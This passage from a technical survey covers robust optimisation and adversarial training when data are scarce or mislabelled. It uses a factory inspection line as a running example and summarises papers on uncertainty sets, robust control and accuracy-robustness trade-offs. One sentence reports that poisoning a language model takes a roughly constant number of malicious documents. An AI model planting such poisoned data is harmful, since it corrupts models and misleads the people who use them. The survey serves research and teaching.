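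The bound describes the worst problem in a broad family, so a factory that knows something about its inspectors' habits may be able to do better than the bound. But the bound implies that a cleverer training method can't reliably substitute for such knowledge. A small, trustworthy dataset is one source of it. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) used 6,796 high-quality examples in science, mathematics and coding to learn how much weight to give each of about 155,000 noisier human judgments of AI responses. Loss on new questions in those subjects was 15% lower than with equal weighting. Part of the gain may have come from favouring relevant subjects rather than correct labels, and the pump factory has far fewer than 6,796 trusted examples.

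There are good reasons to expect systematic labelling errors, though it is hard to say in general how common they are. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) criticises existing methods for treating errors as random or adversarial, and instead attributes errors to the item, the annotator and the conditions of the work. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) traces systematic noise to ambiguous or incomplete guidelines, and also describes annotators who trust automated labelling tools too much. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) says that a language model used for labelling may consistently misclassify certain topics or give higher scores than people would. A factory that replaced its inspectors with such a model could label a million images cheaply but repeat the same mistake throughout.

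Larger datasets may not dilute deliberate corruption either. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number of malicious documents needed to compromise a language model stayed roughly constant as its training set grew.

### Three sources of failure

If more data won't remove an error, a designer can try to tolerate it by including it in the uncertainty set. Bennouna and Van Parys show that the shape of the set then matters as much as its size. They distinguish three reasons why a decision that looks good on the data may do badly in use:

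- Statistical error comes from having a finite sample.
- Noise, in their narrower sense, is a limited error that may affect every data point, such as a sensor that reads slightly high.
- Misspecification means that a small share of the data points are wholly wrong and may carry no information at all.

More data doesn't always remove the effect of random noise either. Random errors cancel in an average, but not in every quantity a designer may need, such as the share of readings above a limit. If every bolt hole has exactly the right depth and the gauge's random error has a standard deviation of 10 micrometres, about 16% of readings will be more than 10 micrometres too deep. That share would stay about the same after another million readings, and a factory that rejects holes based on these readings would keep scrapping good housings.

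To see how the sets differ, suppose the factory records the light level at each inspection. Half the inspections take place in shade, at 50 units, and half in sun, at 90. The table lists three ways the records can misrepresent this and gives the distance between the records and the truth by three measures.

| What went wrong | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Wasserstein distance | Share of readings off by more than 1 unit |
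|---|---|---|---|
| Unlucky sample: 60% shade, 40% sun | 0.02 | 4 | 10% |
| Sensor reads 1 unit high | infinite | 1 | 0% |
| Faulty sensor: 1% of readings are 1,000 | infinite | 9.3 | 1% |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares how often each value occurs. A set with a radius of 0.02 is enough to protect against the unlucky sample, and Bennouna and Van Parys regard such sets as an efficient protection against statistical error. But the divergence is infinite if the records contain any value that never truly occurs. When the sensor reads 1 unit high, the records contain 51 and 91, which never truly occur, so no set with a finite radius includes the true distribution.

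The Wasserstein distance is the average distance readings must move to turn the records into the truth. A radius of 1 is enough to cover the slightly inaccurate sensor, but the factory would need a radius of 4 to cover the unlucky sample, because a tenth of the readings must move 40 units. A set that large would also allow every reading to be wrong by 4 units, so the factory would be guarding against errors it has no reason to expect. Misspecification is even harder to cover, because a single absurd reading can be arbitrarily far from the truth. The measure in the last column handles it by counting the readings that moved too far, regardless of how far they moved.

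Bennouna and Van Parys therefore combine the two measures that suit the problem. Their set allows a limited error in every reading and any error at all in a share α of them, and it uses a Kullback–Leibler radius r to allow for an unlucky sample. If the first two limits are correct, the chance that any decision's loss exceeds the prediction falls exponentially as data accumulate. They also prove that no other method with the same guarantee makes less pessimistic predictions. The designer has to supply all three settings and should match them to the data, using a larger r for scarce but accurate records and allowing for more corruption in abundant but unreliable ones.

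The allowance for corrupted records doesn't shrink with more data. If we ignore the other two sources, the method replaces the cheapest share α of the recorded outcomes with the worst possible one. If the factory's recorded costs average 4 euros a day and the worst possible day costs 500, allowing for 1% corrupted records raises the predicted cost to about 9 euros, whether the log covers a month or ten years.

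The method also treats every record as equally suspect. With the mislabelled cracks, a factory could set α to 1.2% and get a valid upper limit on its average cost, but the method would not show that the errors were all beside the bolt holes. Someone would have to cut open and inspect a few housings to find that out.

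## How much performance does a robust design give up?

The price of robustness is how much worse a robust design performs than the nominal design when the nominal design's assumptions hold exactly. On the inspection line, Design B costs 2 euros more per 100 housings on a clean day. The loss is usually small if the design guards against slight or independent errors, and much larger if it guards against everything going wrong at once.

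### Planning for some things to go wrong

The most cautious plan allows for every uncertain quantity taking its worst value at once, which rarely happens. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a less cautious rule in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). The designer sets a budget, Γ (capital gamma), and the plan has to work as long as no more than Γ quantities take their worst values together.

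Suppose the factory is deciding how many trays of housings to inspect in a 480-minute shift. A tray should take 4 minutes, but any tray may take up to a minute more or less. If the factory plans n trays and at most Γ of them take the extra minute, the work fits into the shift when

4n + Γ ≤ 480

The table's last column assumes that each tray is independently either a full minute slow or a full minute fast, with equal probability.

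| Budget Γ | Trays planned | Output given up | Chance of overrunning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 0% | 46% |
| 20 | 115 | 4.2% | 3% |
| 32 | 112 | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| 96 | 96 | 20% | 0% |

Giving up a third as much output as full protection requires therefore removes nearly all the risk. Fast trays offset slow ones, so the total time for 112 trays typically varies by about √112, or 11 minutes, although the worst case is an overrun of 112 minutes. Even if the deviations are known only to be independent, symmetric and no larger than a minute, the chance of overrunning is at most exp(−Γ²/2n), which is about 1% when Γ is 32. The budget needed for a given level of risk grows with √n while output grows with n, so protection takes a smaller share of output as the plan gets longer.

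This trade-off works only if trays slow down independently. If a worn bearing slows every tray to 5 minutes, 112 trays take 560 minutes, and allowing for 32 slow trays is not enough. Only the 96-tray plan still works, and it gives up 20% of output. Tolerating systematic errors therefore sacrifices more performance than tolerating random ones, and systematic errors are also harder to remove with more data.

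### Why the first bit of robustness is cheap

Distributionally robust optimisation also gives up little average performance when the amount of robustness is small. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, found that adding a little robustness cuts the variance of outcomes much more than it lowers their mean.

Let f be the reward that a design earns on each of n past cases, so higher is better. An imaginary opponent may put more weight on the bad cases and less on the good ones, but incurs a penalty for departing from equal weights. The larger the setting δ is, the smaller the penalty. When δ is zero, the opponent can't change the weights, and the designer maximises the average reward.

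Suppose the opponent changes the weight of case i from 1/n to (1 + tᵢ)/n, where the tᵢ add up to zero. For small changes, the penalty is about c/(2δ) times the average of tᵢ², where c is a constant that depends on the type of penalty. The opponent does the most damage by setting tᵢ to −(δ/c) times the difference between the reward in case i and the average reward. This lowers the average by (δ/c) × variance, and the penalty gives half of that back. What remains for the designer to maximise is approximately

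mean reward − (δ/2c) × variance of reward

A small change from the nominal design can reduce variance with little loss in mean performance. The nominal design maximises the mean, so the mean is flat there and a small change of size s lowers it only in proportion to s². The variance usually isn't flat at that point, so it can fall in proportion to s. Suppose the mean is 100 − 2s² and the variance is 400 − 80s. With s = 0.1, the mean falls by 0.02% and the variance by 2%. With s = 1, the mean falls by 2% and the variance by 20%. The percentage cut in variance is 100 times the loss in the mean for the small change but only 10 times for the large one, because each further cut in variance of the same size lowers the mean by more than the last.

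Gotoh and colleagues tested this on two datasets, repeatedly resampling the existing data to estimate performance on new data. The first task was to diagnose breast cancer from 569 samples with logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. A modest setting of δ reduced the variance of the reward by about 33% and improved the mean by 1.1%. A setting twice as large reduced the variance by almost 40% and left the mean roughly unchanged. The second task was to choose a portfolio of ten assets from 50 months of returns. Every level of robustness lowered the investor's expected utility, but one setting reduced the variance by 42% while lowering expected utility by only 0.07%.

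Lower variance limits the damage from a wrong model. If the true distribution differs slightly from the assumed one, the expected reward can change by at most the reward's standard deviation times a measure of the difference. A 42% cut in variance lowers the standard deviation, and therefore this limit, by 24%.

The 0.07% figure, though, depends on an arbitrary zero point for utility. Adding a constant to utility would change the percentage without changing any investor's choice. Resampling 50 months of returns also can't show what would happen in a market unlike any of those months. The theory applies to large samples, small δ and rewards with diminishing returns, so it doesn't establish how much performance a design gives up to guard against a large shift.

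The portfolio example also shows that robustness doesn't always raise average performance, even when data are scarce. A designer who cared only about the average would have chosen no robustness for the portfolio. Robustness sometimes does raise the average, as in the cancer example. Gotoh and colleagues explain why, and prove that the gain is small and disappears as the sample grows.

A designer can also decide in advance how much performance to give up. *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues, 2022) does this for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by trial and reward. The method keeps the policy's reward in undisturbed conditions within a chosen tolerance of the best achievable, then looks for the policy that loses least when noise corrupts its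 observations. On the inspection line, a tolerance of 1 euro would rule out Design B, while a tolerance of 2 euros would allow it. Without such a limit, the search could end with the equivalent of a classifier that rejects every housing, because a policy that always behaves the same way is maximally robust by the paper's definition.

### Controlling a machine from an estimated model

In the examples so far, the designer accepts lower average performance in exchange for protection. Control engineers have studied a case in which a robust design can perform better or worse on average than a non-robust one, depending on how accurately they have estimated the machine's behaviour.

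Their standard test problem is the linear quadratic regulator. A machine has a state x, such as its deviation from a target position, and the controller applies an input u at each step. The state then changes according to

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + wₜ

where A and B describe the machine and w is random noise. The cost is the long-run average of x′Qx + u′Ru, so the controller pays for deviations and for effort. The engineers choose Q and R, but they have to estimate A and B from experiments, with an error of at most ε.

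*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a single state. The true A is 1.05, so deviations grow by 5% per step without control. B is 1, Q is 1 and R is 1,000, which penalizes effort heavily. A controller that applies u = kx multiplies the deviation by 1.05 + k at each step, so it must bring that sum below 1. Suppose the engineers know B but estimate A as 1.01. If they treat the estimate as true, they will choose k = −0.0424. The multiplier is then about 1.008, so deviations keep growing and the cost has no limit.

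A simple cautious alternative is to design for the largest plausible value of A, the estimate plus ε. The table extends the example by comparing the two approaches' average extra cost, relative to the best possible controller, when the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by exactly ε.

| Error ε | Treating the estimate as true | Designing for the largest plausible A |
|---|---|---|
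| 0.04 | unlimited | 28% |
| 0.02 | 16.7% | 10.5% |
| 0.01 | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| 0.005 | 0.7% | 1.1% |

The cautious design performs better when the estimate is poor and worse when it is good, again because the cost is flat at its best point. A small error in A causes a proportional error in k, which adds cost in proportion to its square. Halving a small ε therefore cuts the extra cost to about a quarter. The cautious design is deliberately set too high, so its error is either zero or 2ε. Its average squared error is 2ε², twice that of the other approach, and its extra cost is also twice as large once ε is very small.

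When ε is large, it is safer to err toward too strong a response. This wastes a little effort, but too weak a response brings the machine close to instability, where performance worsens without limit.

The general theory developed in the same direction. Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, propose fitting a model, estimating its error, and then searching for a controller that keeps every model within that error stable. They prove that, relative to the lowest achievable cost, the extra cost is at most

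5 (ε_A + ε_B ‖K*‖) × S

where ε_A and ε_B are the errors in A and B, ‖K*‖ is the strength of the best controller, and S measures how strongly disturbances build up under that controller. The result holds as long as the expression without the 5 is no more than 1/5. In the one-state example S is about 18, so the guarantee covers errors in A of up to 0.011. With an error of 0.005, it promises an extra cost of at most 45% (on the square root of the average cost, which is the measure they use). The simple cautious design in the table did far better than that, so the bound is a better guide to how the cost scales than to its size.

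Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) proved in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that treating the estimate as true gives an extra cost proportional to ε² instead of ε. The estimation error ε typically shrinks as 1/√N with N experiments, so the extra cost shrinks as 1/N, compared with 1/√N in the earlier guarantee for the robust method. But the faster guarantee requires a much smaller ε than the earlier one. Mania and colleagues conclude that robustness remains important when uncertainty is moderate. This fits the simulations by Dean and colleagues, in which controllers that ignored the estimation error were often unstable, while the robust method found a stable one from few observations.

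Fujinami and colleagues analysed a robust design that minimises worst-case regret, the largest gap across plausible models between the design's cost and the lowest cost achievable for that model. They proved that its extra cost shrinks as 1/N as data accumulate, the same rate as for the non-robust alternative, so the two rates differ only in the constant.

To see where that difference comes from, suppose a model has ten unknown parameters. An error in one of them adds 10 units of cost, and an error in each of the others adds 1. Treating the estimate as true adds the sum of these, 19. The bound for the robust design is instead ten times the largest one, or 100. If all ten parameters mattered equally, the two figures would be the same. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that the robust design really does have this kind of extra cost, but they have only proved an upper bound.

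Domain randomisation, a method popular in robotics, samples many plausible models and chooses the controller with the lowest average cost across them. If the samples are spread evenly over the region that the data leave plausible, the extra cost eventually shrinks at the best possible rate, as it does for a design that treats the estimate as true. In simulations of a slightly unstable system with three states, repeated 500 times, domain randomisation and the robust design both achieved stability with fewer experiments than the estimate-only design. With more data, domain randomisation improved faster than the robust design and matched the estimate-only design. It also outperformed the estimate-only design on a simulated pendulum when data were scarce.

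Domain randomisation therefore seems to give most of the protection without the lasting penalty, but the evidence for the protection comes only from simulations. Its performance guarantee requires even more experiments than the guarantee for trusting the estimate, and both requirements are unrealistic. In the one-state example, the requirement for trusting the estimate includes a factor of 112¹⁰ (about 3 × 10²⁰), and the requirement for the robust design includes a factor of 112⁴ (about 160 million). These numbers of experiments are sufficient but probably far larger than necessary.

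All these results also assume that the machine is linear and that the estimation error shrinks with more data. If a faulty sensor left an error of 0.02, in an unknown direction, in every estimate of A, the cautious design in the table would keep its advantage however many experiments the engineers ran. So the finding that the non-robust design eventually wins applies to random error.

### When accuracy and robustness conflict

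With a classifier, designers may have to give up accuracy on clean inputs to gain accuracy on disturbed ones. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, relates the two through a third quantity, the share of predictions that a disturbance leaves unchanged. For two equally common classes, and a classifier that predicts each equally often, the relation is

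accuracy when disturbed = A × S + (1 − A) × (1 − S)

Here A is the accuracy on clean inputs and S is the share of predictions that stay the same when the input is disturbed. The classifier gets a disturbed input right if its original prediction was right and stayed the same, or was wrong and changed.

Suppose one classifier is 95% accurate on clean images and dust leaves 90% of its predictions unchanged, so it is 86% accurate in dust. A second is 90% accurate on clean images, but dust leaves 97% of its predictions unchanged, so it is 87.6% accurate in dust. Choosing the second would lower the factory's accuracy by 5 percentage points on clean days and raise it by 1.6 on dusty ones. If all errors are equally serious, that is worthwhile only when more than three quarters of days are dusty.

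Liu states the relation for any number of classes, but it is reliable only for two, since with more classes a wrong prediction can change to another wrong one. The relation also requires that a disturbance be equally likely to change right and wrong predictions. An attacker would change only the right ones, so accuracy would be lower than the formula gives.

The formula shows how much performance is lost when accuracy and stability conflict, but it doesn't explain why they conflict. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued that a classifier sometimes can't be both accurate and stable, even with unlimited data, because some informative features are fragile. The inspection line can illustrate their argument.

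Suppose half of all housings are defective, and each is judged from an image. One sturdy feature, such as a visible shadow along a crack, has the value 1 or −1 and gives the correct verdict 95% of the time. The image also has 100 faint texture features. Each averages 0.3 on good housings and −0.3 on defective ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and all the features err independently. The sign of a single faint feature is right 62% of the time, but the average of all 100 has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time.

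An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.6 can't reverse the sturdy feature, but can shift all the faint features of a good housing so that they look exactly like those of a defective one. A classifier that relies on the faint features then falls from 99.9% accuracy to 0.1%, while one that relies on the sturdy feature stays at 95%. The robust classifier gives up 4.9 points of clean accuracy.

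No cleverer way of combining the features avoids this. Consider an image whose sturdy feature indicates a good housing and whose faint features indicate a defective one. Without an attack, it probably shows a defective housing with a misleading sturdy feature, which happens for 5% of defective housings. With an attack, it shows a good housing with altered faint features, which happens for 95% of good ones. The two images look the same, so a classifier that judges the first correctly has to misjudge the second, and the second is 19 times as common. It follows that

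accuracy under attack ≤ 19 × error rate on clean images

A classifier that is 99% accurate on clean images can therefore be at most 19% accurate under attack, while one that is 95% accurate on clean images can reach 95% under attack. More data wouldn't change these limits, because the calculation already assumes the designer knows the exact distribution of every feature.

Yang and colleagues replied that this conflict need not arise when the classes are well separated. In the example, the faint features of good and defective housings overlap, and the attacker can shift those of one class to match the other. Suppose instead that every image of a good housing differs from every image of a defective one by more than 2r, and that an attacker can alter an image by at most r. A classifier could then assign each image to the nearer class. An altered image lies within r of its own class and more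 than r from the other, so the classifier makes no errors on clean or altered images.

Both arguments are correct, and they apply to different problems. Which one applies to a real task depends on whether its classes differ by more than the changes the designer wants to tolerate. A large scratch across a housing may easily meet this condition, but a hairline crack may change so few pixels that a little dirt could hide it.

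The factory can't tell how far apart the classes really are by measuring the gap in its 300 images. The closest pair of images from different classes in a sample is never closer, and is usually further apart, than the closest such pair among all possible images, so a small dataset tends to make the classes look better separated than they are. The nearest-class rule also requires the designer to know where each class lies, so even if a perfect classifier exists, the available examples may not be enough to find it.

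A trained classifier can thus show a conflict between accuracy and robustness that isn't inherent in the task. Liu divides a classifier's avoidable error into a part due to the finite training set, which should approach zero as data accumulate, and a part due to the chosen family of models, which may not include a good enough classifier. The same division helps diagnose a loss of accuracy from robust training. If the loss comes from too few examples, more data should reduce it. If it comes from an unsuitable family of models, the designer needs a different family. If the classes overlap within the allowed changes, neither more data nor a different family will remove the loss, and the designer has to accept it or require robustness only to smaller changes.

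The factory could test for the first cause by training a standard and a robust classifier on 100, 200 and 300 images and checking whether the gap between them narrows. With so few images, differences of a few points would be hard to distinguish from chance, and robust training can itself hurt performance.

Some apparent conflicts between robustness and performance come from how researchers measure robustness. Liu distinguishes changes that leave the correct answer alone from those that alter it. Dust on the lens doesn't make a good housing defective, but a knock from a robot arm might crack it. If the test still labels the cracked housing as good, it penalizes a classifier that correctly rejects it. A classifier that misses small cracks would score better on that test but serve the factory worse.

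## Can training for robustness do harm when data are scarce?

With few examples, adversarial training can produce a classifier that makes more errors under attack than standard training would, even though it is meant to reduce them. Sparse data can make robustness more valuable, but they also make it harder to learn. A factory with 300 images may therefore need a robust classifier but be unable to train one.

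### Robust classifiers need more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared the number of examples needed to train an accurate classifier with the number needed to train a robust one. In their main model, an image has d features and belongs to one of two equally likely classes. The features average θ in one class and −θ in the other, where θ is an unknown list of d numbers of typical size 1. Each feature also has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. If σ is below a constant times d^(1/4), one labelled example is enough to train a classifier with at most 1% error on unaltered images.

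The attacker may change each feature by up to ε, and the robust error is the share of test images the classifier gets wrong under the worst allowed change. When the noise is near that limit, a low robust error requires roughly ε²√d examples, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor.

To see why, suppose an image has 400 × 400 pixels, so d is 160,000. Each pixel averages 1 or −1 on good housings and the opposite on defective ones. The noise has a standard deviation of 10, and the attacker can change each pixel by 0.25. A simple classifier flips the sign of every pixel in the defective training images, then averages all the training images into a template. To classify a new image, it multiplies each pixel by the matching template pixel, adds the products, and accepts the housing if the total is positive.

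| Training images | Error on unaltered images | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.01% | nearly 100% |
| 2 | below 0.01% | 99% |
| 5 | below 0.01% | 23% |
| 10 | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |

A template made from one image is mostly noise. This hardly matters on unaltered images, because the errors at 160,000 pixels largely cancel. But an attacker can change every pixel in the direction that lowers the total, so the effects add up. The template's values average about 8 in size, so the attack subtracts 0.25 × 8, or 2, from the total for each pixel, while the true signal adds only 1. With n training images, the noise in the template shrinks and the attack's effect falls to about 2/√n per pixel, which is less than the signal once n exceeds 4. The number of images needed is proportional to ε²σ², and σ² can be as large as a constant times √d, which gives the ε²√d in the theorem.

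A better learning method can't solve this problem. Schmidt and colleagues prove that with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every method has a robust error close to 50% or worse. With so few examples, the best estimate of each feature's average is so close to zero that an attacker can shift each class by that amount. After the shift, the training data no longer help tell the two classes apart. The shift depends on the training data and the true class but not on the classifier, so the result also applies to distribution shifts not designed to fool a particular model.

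The cost depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every feature is 1 or −1, with some features flipped at random. A classifier can then round each altered feature back to 1 or −1, which undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding step to the network greatly reduced the number of examples it needed. The same step made no significant difference on the colour photographs in CIFAR-10.

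Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 images of house numbers. The networks always needed significantly more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network could fit all the training images even under attack, but its accuracy on test images fell from about 87% when they were unaltered to 47% under attack. In *It Is All About Data* (2023), Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers and also concluded that robust models need more examples, especially when inputs have many features. They caution that most of the theory uses very simple distributions and most of the experiments use images.

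These results show that robustness is harder to learn than accuracy, whatever the method, but they don't show that adversarial training does harm. In the experiments by Schmidt and colleagues, training against the largest alterations almost always gave the best accuracy under attack.

### More data can widen the gap at first

Adversarial training often reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that this disadvantage can grow with more data before it shrinks. They compare the average loss of adversarially trained and ordinarily trained models on unaltered data, using a simple classifier that gives each feature a weight of limited size.

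Suppose a feature averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise of standard deviation 2, and the largest allowed weight is 1. Standard training gives the feature full weight, in the direction indicated by the training data. Adversarial training does the same only if the feature's average in the training data is further from zero than ε, because otherwise the attacker could reverse its sign. The table shows the resulting extra loss on unaltered data when ε is 0.8.

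| Training examples | Extra loss from adversarial training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.14 |
| 16 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.16 |
| 400 | 0.02 |

With one example, the direction is so uncertain that ignoring the feature does little harm. With 16, the data usually give the right direction, but the average still often falls within 0.8 of zero, so adversarial training discards a useful feature. With 400, the average is almost always close to 1, and both methods use the feature. If ε were 1.2, the average would settle inside the range that adversarial training ignores, and the gap between the two methods would keep growing towards a fixed limit as examples were added.

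So if a factory added images and the gap widened, more data might still close it. Chen and colleagues point out that predicting the turning point requires knowing the true distribution and the strength of the attack. But their result concerns loss on unaltered data, and a designer might accept higher loss there in exchange for fewer errors under attack, if adversarial training does reduce those errors.

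### An attack on the signal

*Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) describes a case in which adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy when data are scarce. The attacks it studies remove some, but not all, of the information that identifies the class. Grease that makes a crack fainter but leaves it visible would be an example.

In their model, one feature determines the class exactly, with a value of r/2 for good housings and −r/2 for defective ones. The other d − 1 features are normal noise with standard deviation σ, unrelated to the class. The attacker can move the informative feature towards zero by up to ε_te, which is less than r/2, so a classifier that used only this feature would never make a mistake. Adversarial training prepares for changes of up to ε_tr.

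The training set has n examples, fewer than the d − 1 irrelevant features, so some combination of those features will separate the examples perfectly by chance. Let γ be the widest margin (the distance from the boundary to the nearest example) that such a combination can achieve. When σ is 1, γ is typically near √((d − 1)/n).

Clarysse and colleagues study the linear classifier that separates the training examples by the widest possible margin, which training approaches if it runs for long enough. This classifier weights the informative feature and the chance combination of irrelevant features in the ratio r/2 to γ. Adversarial training treats the informative feature as if it were already weakened by ε_tr, so the ratio becomes (r/2 − ε_tr) to γ. Because γ stays the same, the classifier relies relatively more on the irrelevant features.

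On a new example under attack, the informative feature adds (r/2 − ε_tr)(r/2 − ε_te) in favour of the right answer. The chance combination is worthless on new examples and adds random noise with standard deviation γ. The classifier fails when the noise outweighs the signal, so

robust error = Φ( −(r/2 − ε_tr) / φ ), where φ = γ / (r/2 − ε_te)

and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A larger training budget ε_tr always increases this error. In this model, then, any amount of adversarial training does harm as long as there are fewer examples than irrelevant features.

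Suppose d = 1,000, n = 50, r = 12 and σ = 1, and both budgets are 4.5. The informative feature is 6 or −6, and an attack can reduce it to 1.5 or −1.5. The chance margin γ is about √(999/50), or 4.47, so φ is about 4.47/1.5, or 2.98. Standard training gives a robust error of Φ(−6/2.98), or about 2%. Adversarial training gives Φ(−1.5/2.98), or about 31%.

The value of φ depends on which 50 examples the designer has. The theorem bounds it between 2.06 and 3.90 with at least 95% probability. Over that range, the robust error is between 0.2% and 6% under standard training and between 23% and 35% under adversarial training, so luck in the sample can't explain the difference.

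Clarysse and colleagues explain the harm by splitting robust error into ordinary error (the error on unaltered inputs) and susceptibility (the share of inputs whose predicted class an attack can change). Robust error can't exceed the sum of the two, but it can be less because some inputs count towards both. They argue that adversarial training reduces susceptibility but raises ordinary error by more. The table shows whether this holds for the example above and for one in which the classes are closer together and both budgets are 2.5.

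| Informative feature | Training | Ordinary error | Susceptibility | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±6 | Standard | below 0.01% | 2% | 2% |
| ±6 | Adversarial | 2% | 31% | 31% |
| ±3 | Standard | 2% | 37% | 37% |
| ±3 | Adversarial | 37% | 21% | 48% |

Their explanation fits the case where the classes are closer together. The classifier changes its answer less often under attack, but only because it gives little weight to the informative feature, and it makes far more errors on unaltered inputs. When the classes are further apart, adversarial training also makes the classifier more susceptible to attack. Clarysse and colleagues recognise both possibilities in an appendix, and expect that susceptibility will usually fall in small samples.

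The harm grows as examples become scarcer, but only up to a point. If d is very large compared with n, standard training also fails to find the informative feature, so the gap between the two methods narrows again.

### The same effect in photographs

Clarysse and colleagues looked for the effect in real images, starting with the Waterbirds dataset. They pasted photographs of water birds and land birds onto random backgrounds and trained a network to tell the two kinds apart. The attacker could brighten or darken the bird, but not the background, by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adversarial training raised the robust error when there were fewer than about 200 training images and lowered it when there were more. The network had been pretrained on ImageNet, but this didn't prevent the harm.

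Stopping training early, a common remedy for overfitting, narrowed the gap but did not close it. With 20 images and early stopping, average robust error was 33.5% for adversarial training and 29.1% for standard training. When the attack blurred the bird as if it were moving, adversarial training was slightly harmful with 20 images but helped with 50.

They also trained four networks on 500 CIFAR-10 images, 50 from each class, and let the attacker cover any 2 × 2 block of pixels with a black square. Each cell gives the result for standard training, then for adversarial training.

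| Network | Ordinary error | Susceptibility | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 44% → 52% | 50% → 40% | 64% → 66% |
| ResNet50 | 45% → 53% | 47% → 45% | 62% → 68% |
| VGG11 | 40% → 48% | 43% → 34% | 55% → 63% |
| VGG16 | 41% → 50% | 48% → 42% | 60% → 65% |

All four networks became less susceptible and less accurate, and their robust error rose. Searching more thoroughly for the most damaging position of the square during training made the robust error worse. This contradicts the usual advice to train against the strongest available attack.

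A test on hand gestures is closest in size to the factory's situation. It used 300 images from ten people to train a simple linear classifier and 200 images from ten others to test it. Robust error rose as the black squares used in training grew larger.

These experiments show that the effect isn't confined to an artificial model, but they are little help in predicting where the crossover lies for another task. The crossover was at about 200 images for changes in lighting, no more than 50 for blur, and above 500 for black squares on CIFAR-10. Each CIFAR-10 experiment used a single subset of images at each size, so the reported variation reflects randomness in training but not the choice of images. The two-point difference for ResNet34 is too small to rely on.

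The theorem is narrow because it assumes a linear classifier, correct labels, and an attack aimed at the informative feature. It also holds when the attacker has a fixed total amount of change to distribute across all the features, because the most effective attack puts all of it on the informative one. It doesn't cover the usual tiny changes to every pixel, which Schmidt and colleagues used in their experiments. Dust or grease over a crack is closer to the attacks Clarysse and colleagues studied.

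More recent work has studied which examples a model learns from, as well as how many. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses a theoretical model in which adding hard training examples lowers an adversarially trained classifier's robust accuracy but raises its ordinary accuracy on hard test examples. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) found that standard training on the easiest 60% of CIFAR-10 gave better accuracy under a weak attack than training on all of it, at least on the easier images. That 60% is still 30,000 images, so the result doesn't show that a factory with only 300 images should discard any of them.

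Adversarial training also remains difficult with larger datasets. According to *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), accuracy under attack often falls sharply late in training, and researchers have linked this to networks memorising examples that are not robust. Early stopping and averaging the network's weights over time help only partly. Large networks tend to gain much more from adversarial training than compact ones, which is a disadvantage for a factory that needs a small, fast model beside the production line.

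### When adversarial training cancels noise

On a different kind of problem, adversarial training can help most when data are scarcest. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) built one problem where adversarial training can either help or hurt, depending on a single setting.

The task is to predict a number y from a number x. Most inputs are whole numbers, and a few lie slightly above or below a whole number. The true value of y is a constant m times the whole number nearest to x, but the y values in the training data also include random noise. Adversarial training requires the prediction to stay the same when x moves slightly away from a whole number.

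If m is 1, the true relationship is a staircase. Standard training needs only a few examples to find a straight line that passes through the middle of every step and predicts well for most inputs. Adversarial training has to flatten the curve around each example, which forces it to fit a staircase. Because 40 examples don't cover every step, its curve is badly wrong on the steps they miss. It does better than standard training when there are 25,000 examples, which cover all the steps.

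If m is 0, the true relationship is a flat line. Standard training on a few noisy examples tends to tilt the line to follow the noise. Adversarial training counteracts that tilt by favoring flatness around each example, so it makes smaller errors, and its advantage is greatest in small samples. The advantage depends on noise, because without noise both methods find the flat line from a single example.

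The cancellation is easy to calculate in a simpler regression studied by Chen and colleagues. Suppose y equals x plus noise, and the only training example has x = 0.02 and y = 0.5. Standard training fits a line through the origin with a slope of 0.5/0.02, or 25, although the true slope is 1. Adversarial training minimises the worst error when x can move by 0.05, which is |0.5 − 0.02w| + 0.05|w|, where w is the slope. Moving the slope away from zero increases the second term by more than it reduces the first, so the best slope is zero. For a new input of 1, standard training predicts 25 and adversarial training predicts 0, when the true answer is about 1. Chen and colleagues prove that with one example and normally distributed inputs, the expected squared error is infinite for standard training and finite for adversarial training.

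Raghunathan and colleagues saw a similar benefit on MNIST. An adversarially trained network made fewer errors on unaltered digits than a standard one, and the difference was largest when there were few training images. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training usually raised the error on unaltered images, though the increase shrank as the training set grew. With only about 100 training images, however, it could do slightly better than standard training, which their staircase example doesn't explain.

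These comparisons mostly concern ordinary error, so they don't contradict Clarysse and colleagues. On the staircase, adversarial training had the lower robust error at every sample size, even where its ordinary error was higher. Training for robustness on small samples can therefore make a model less accurate, and when the attack targets the informative feature, it can make the model less robust as well.

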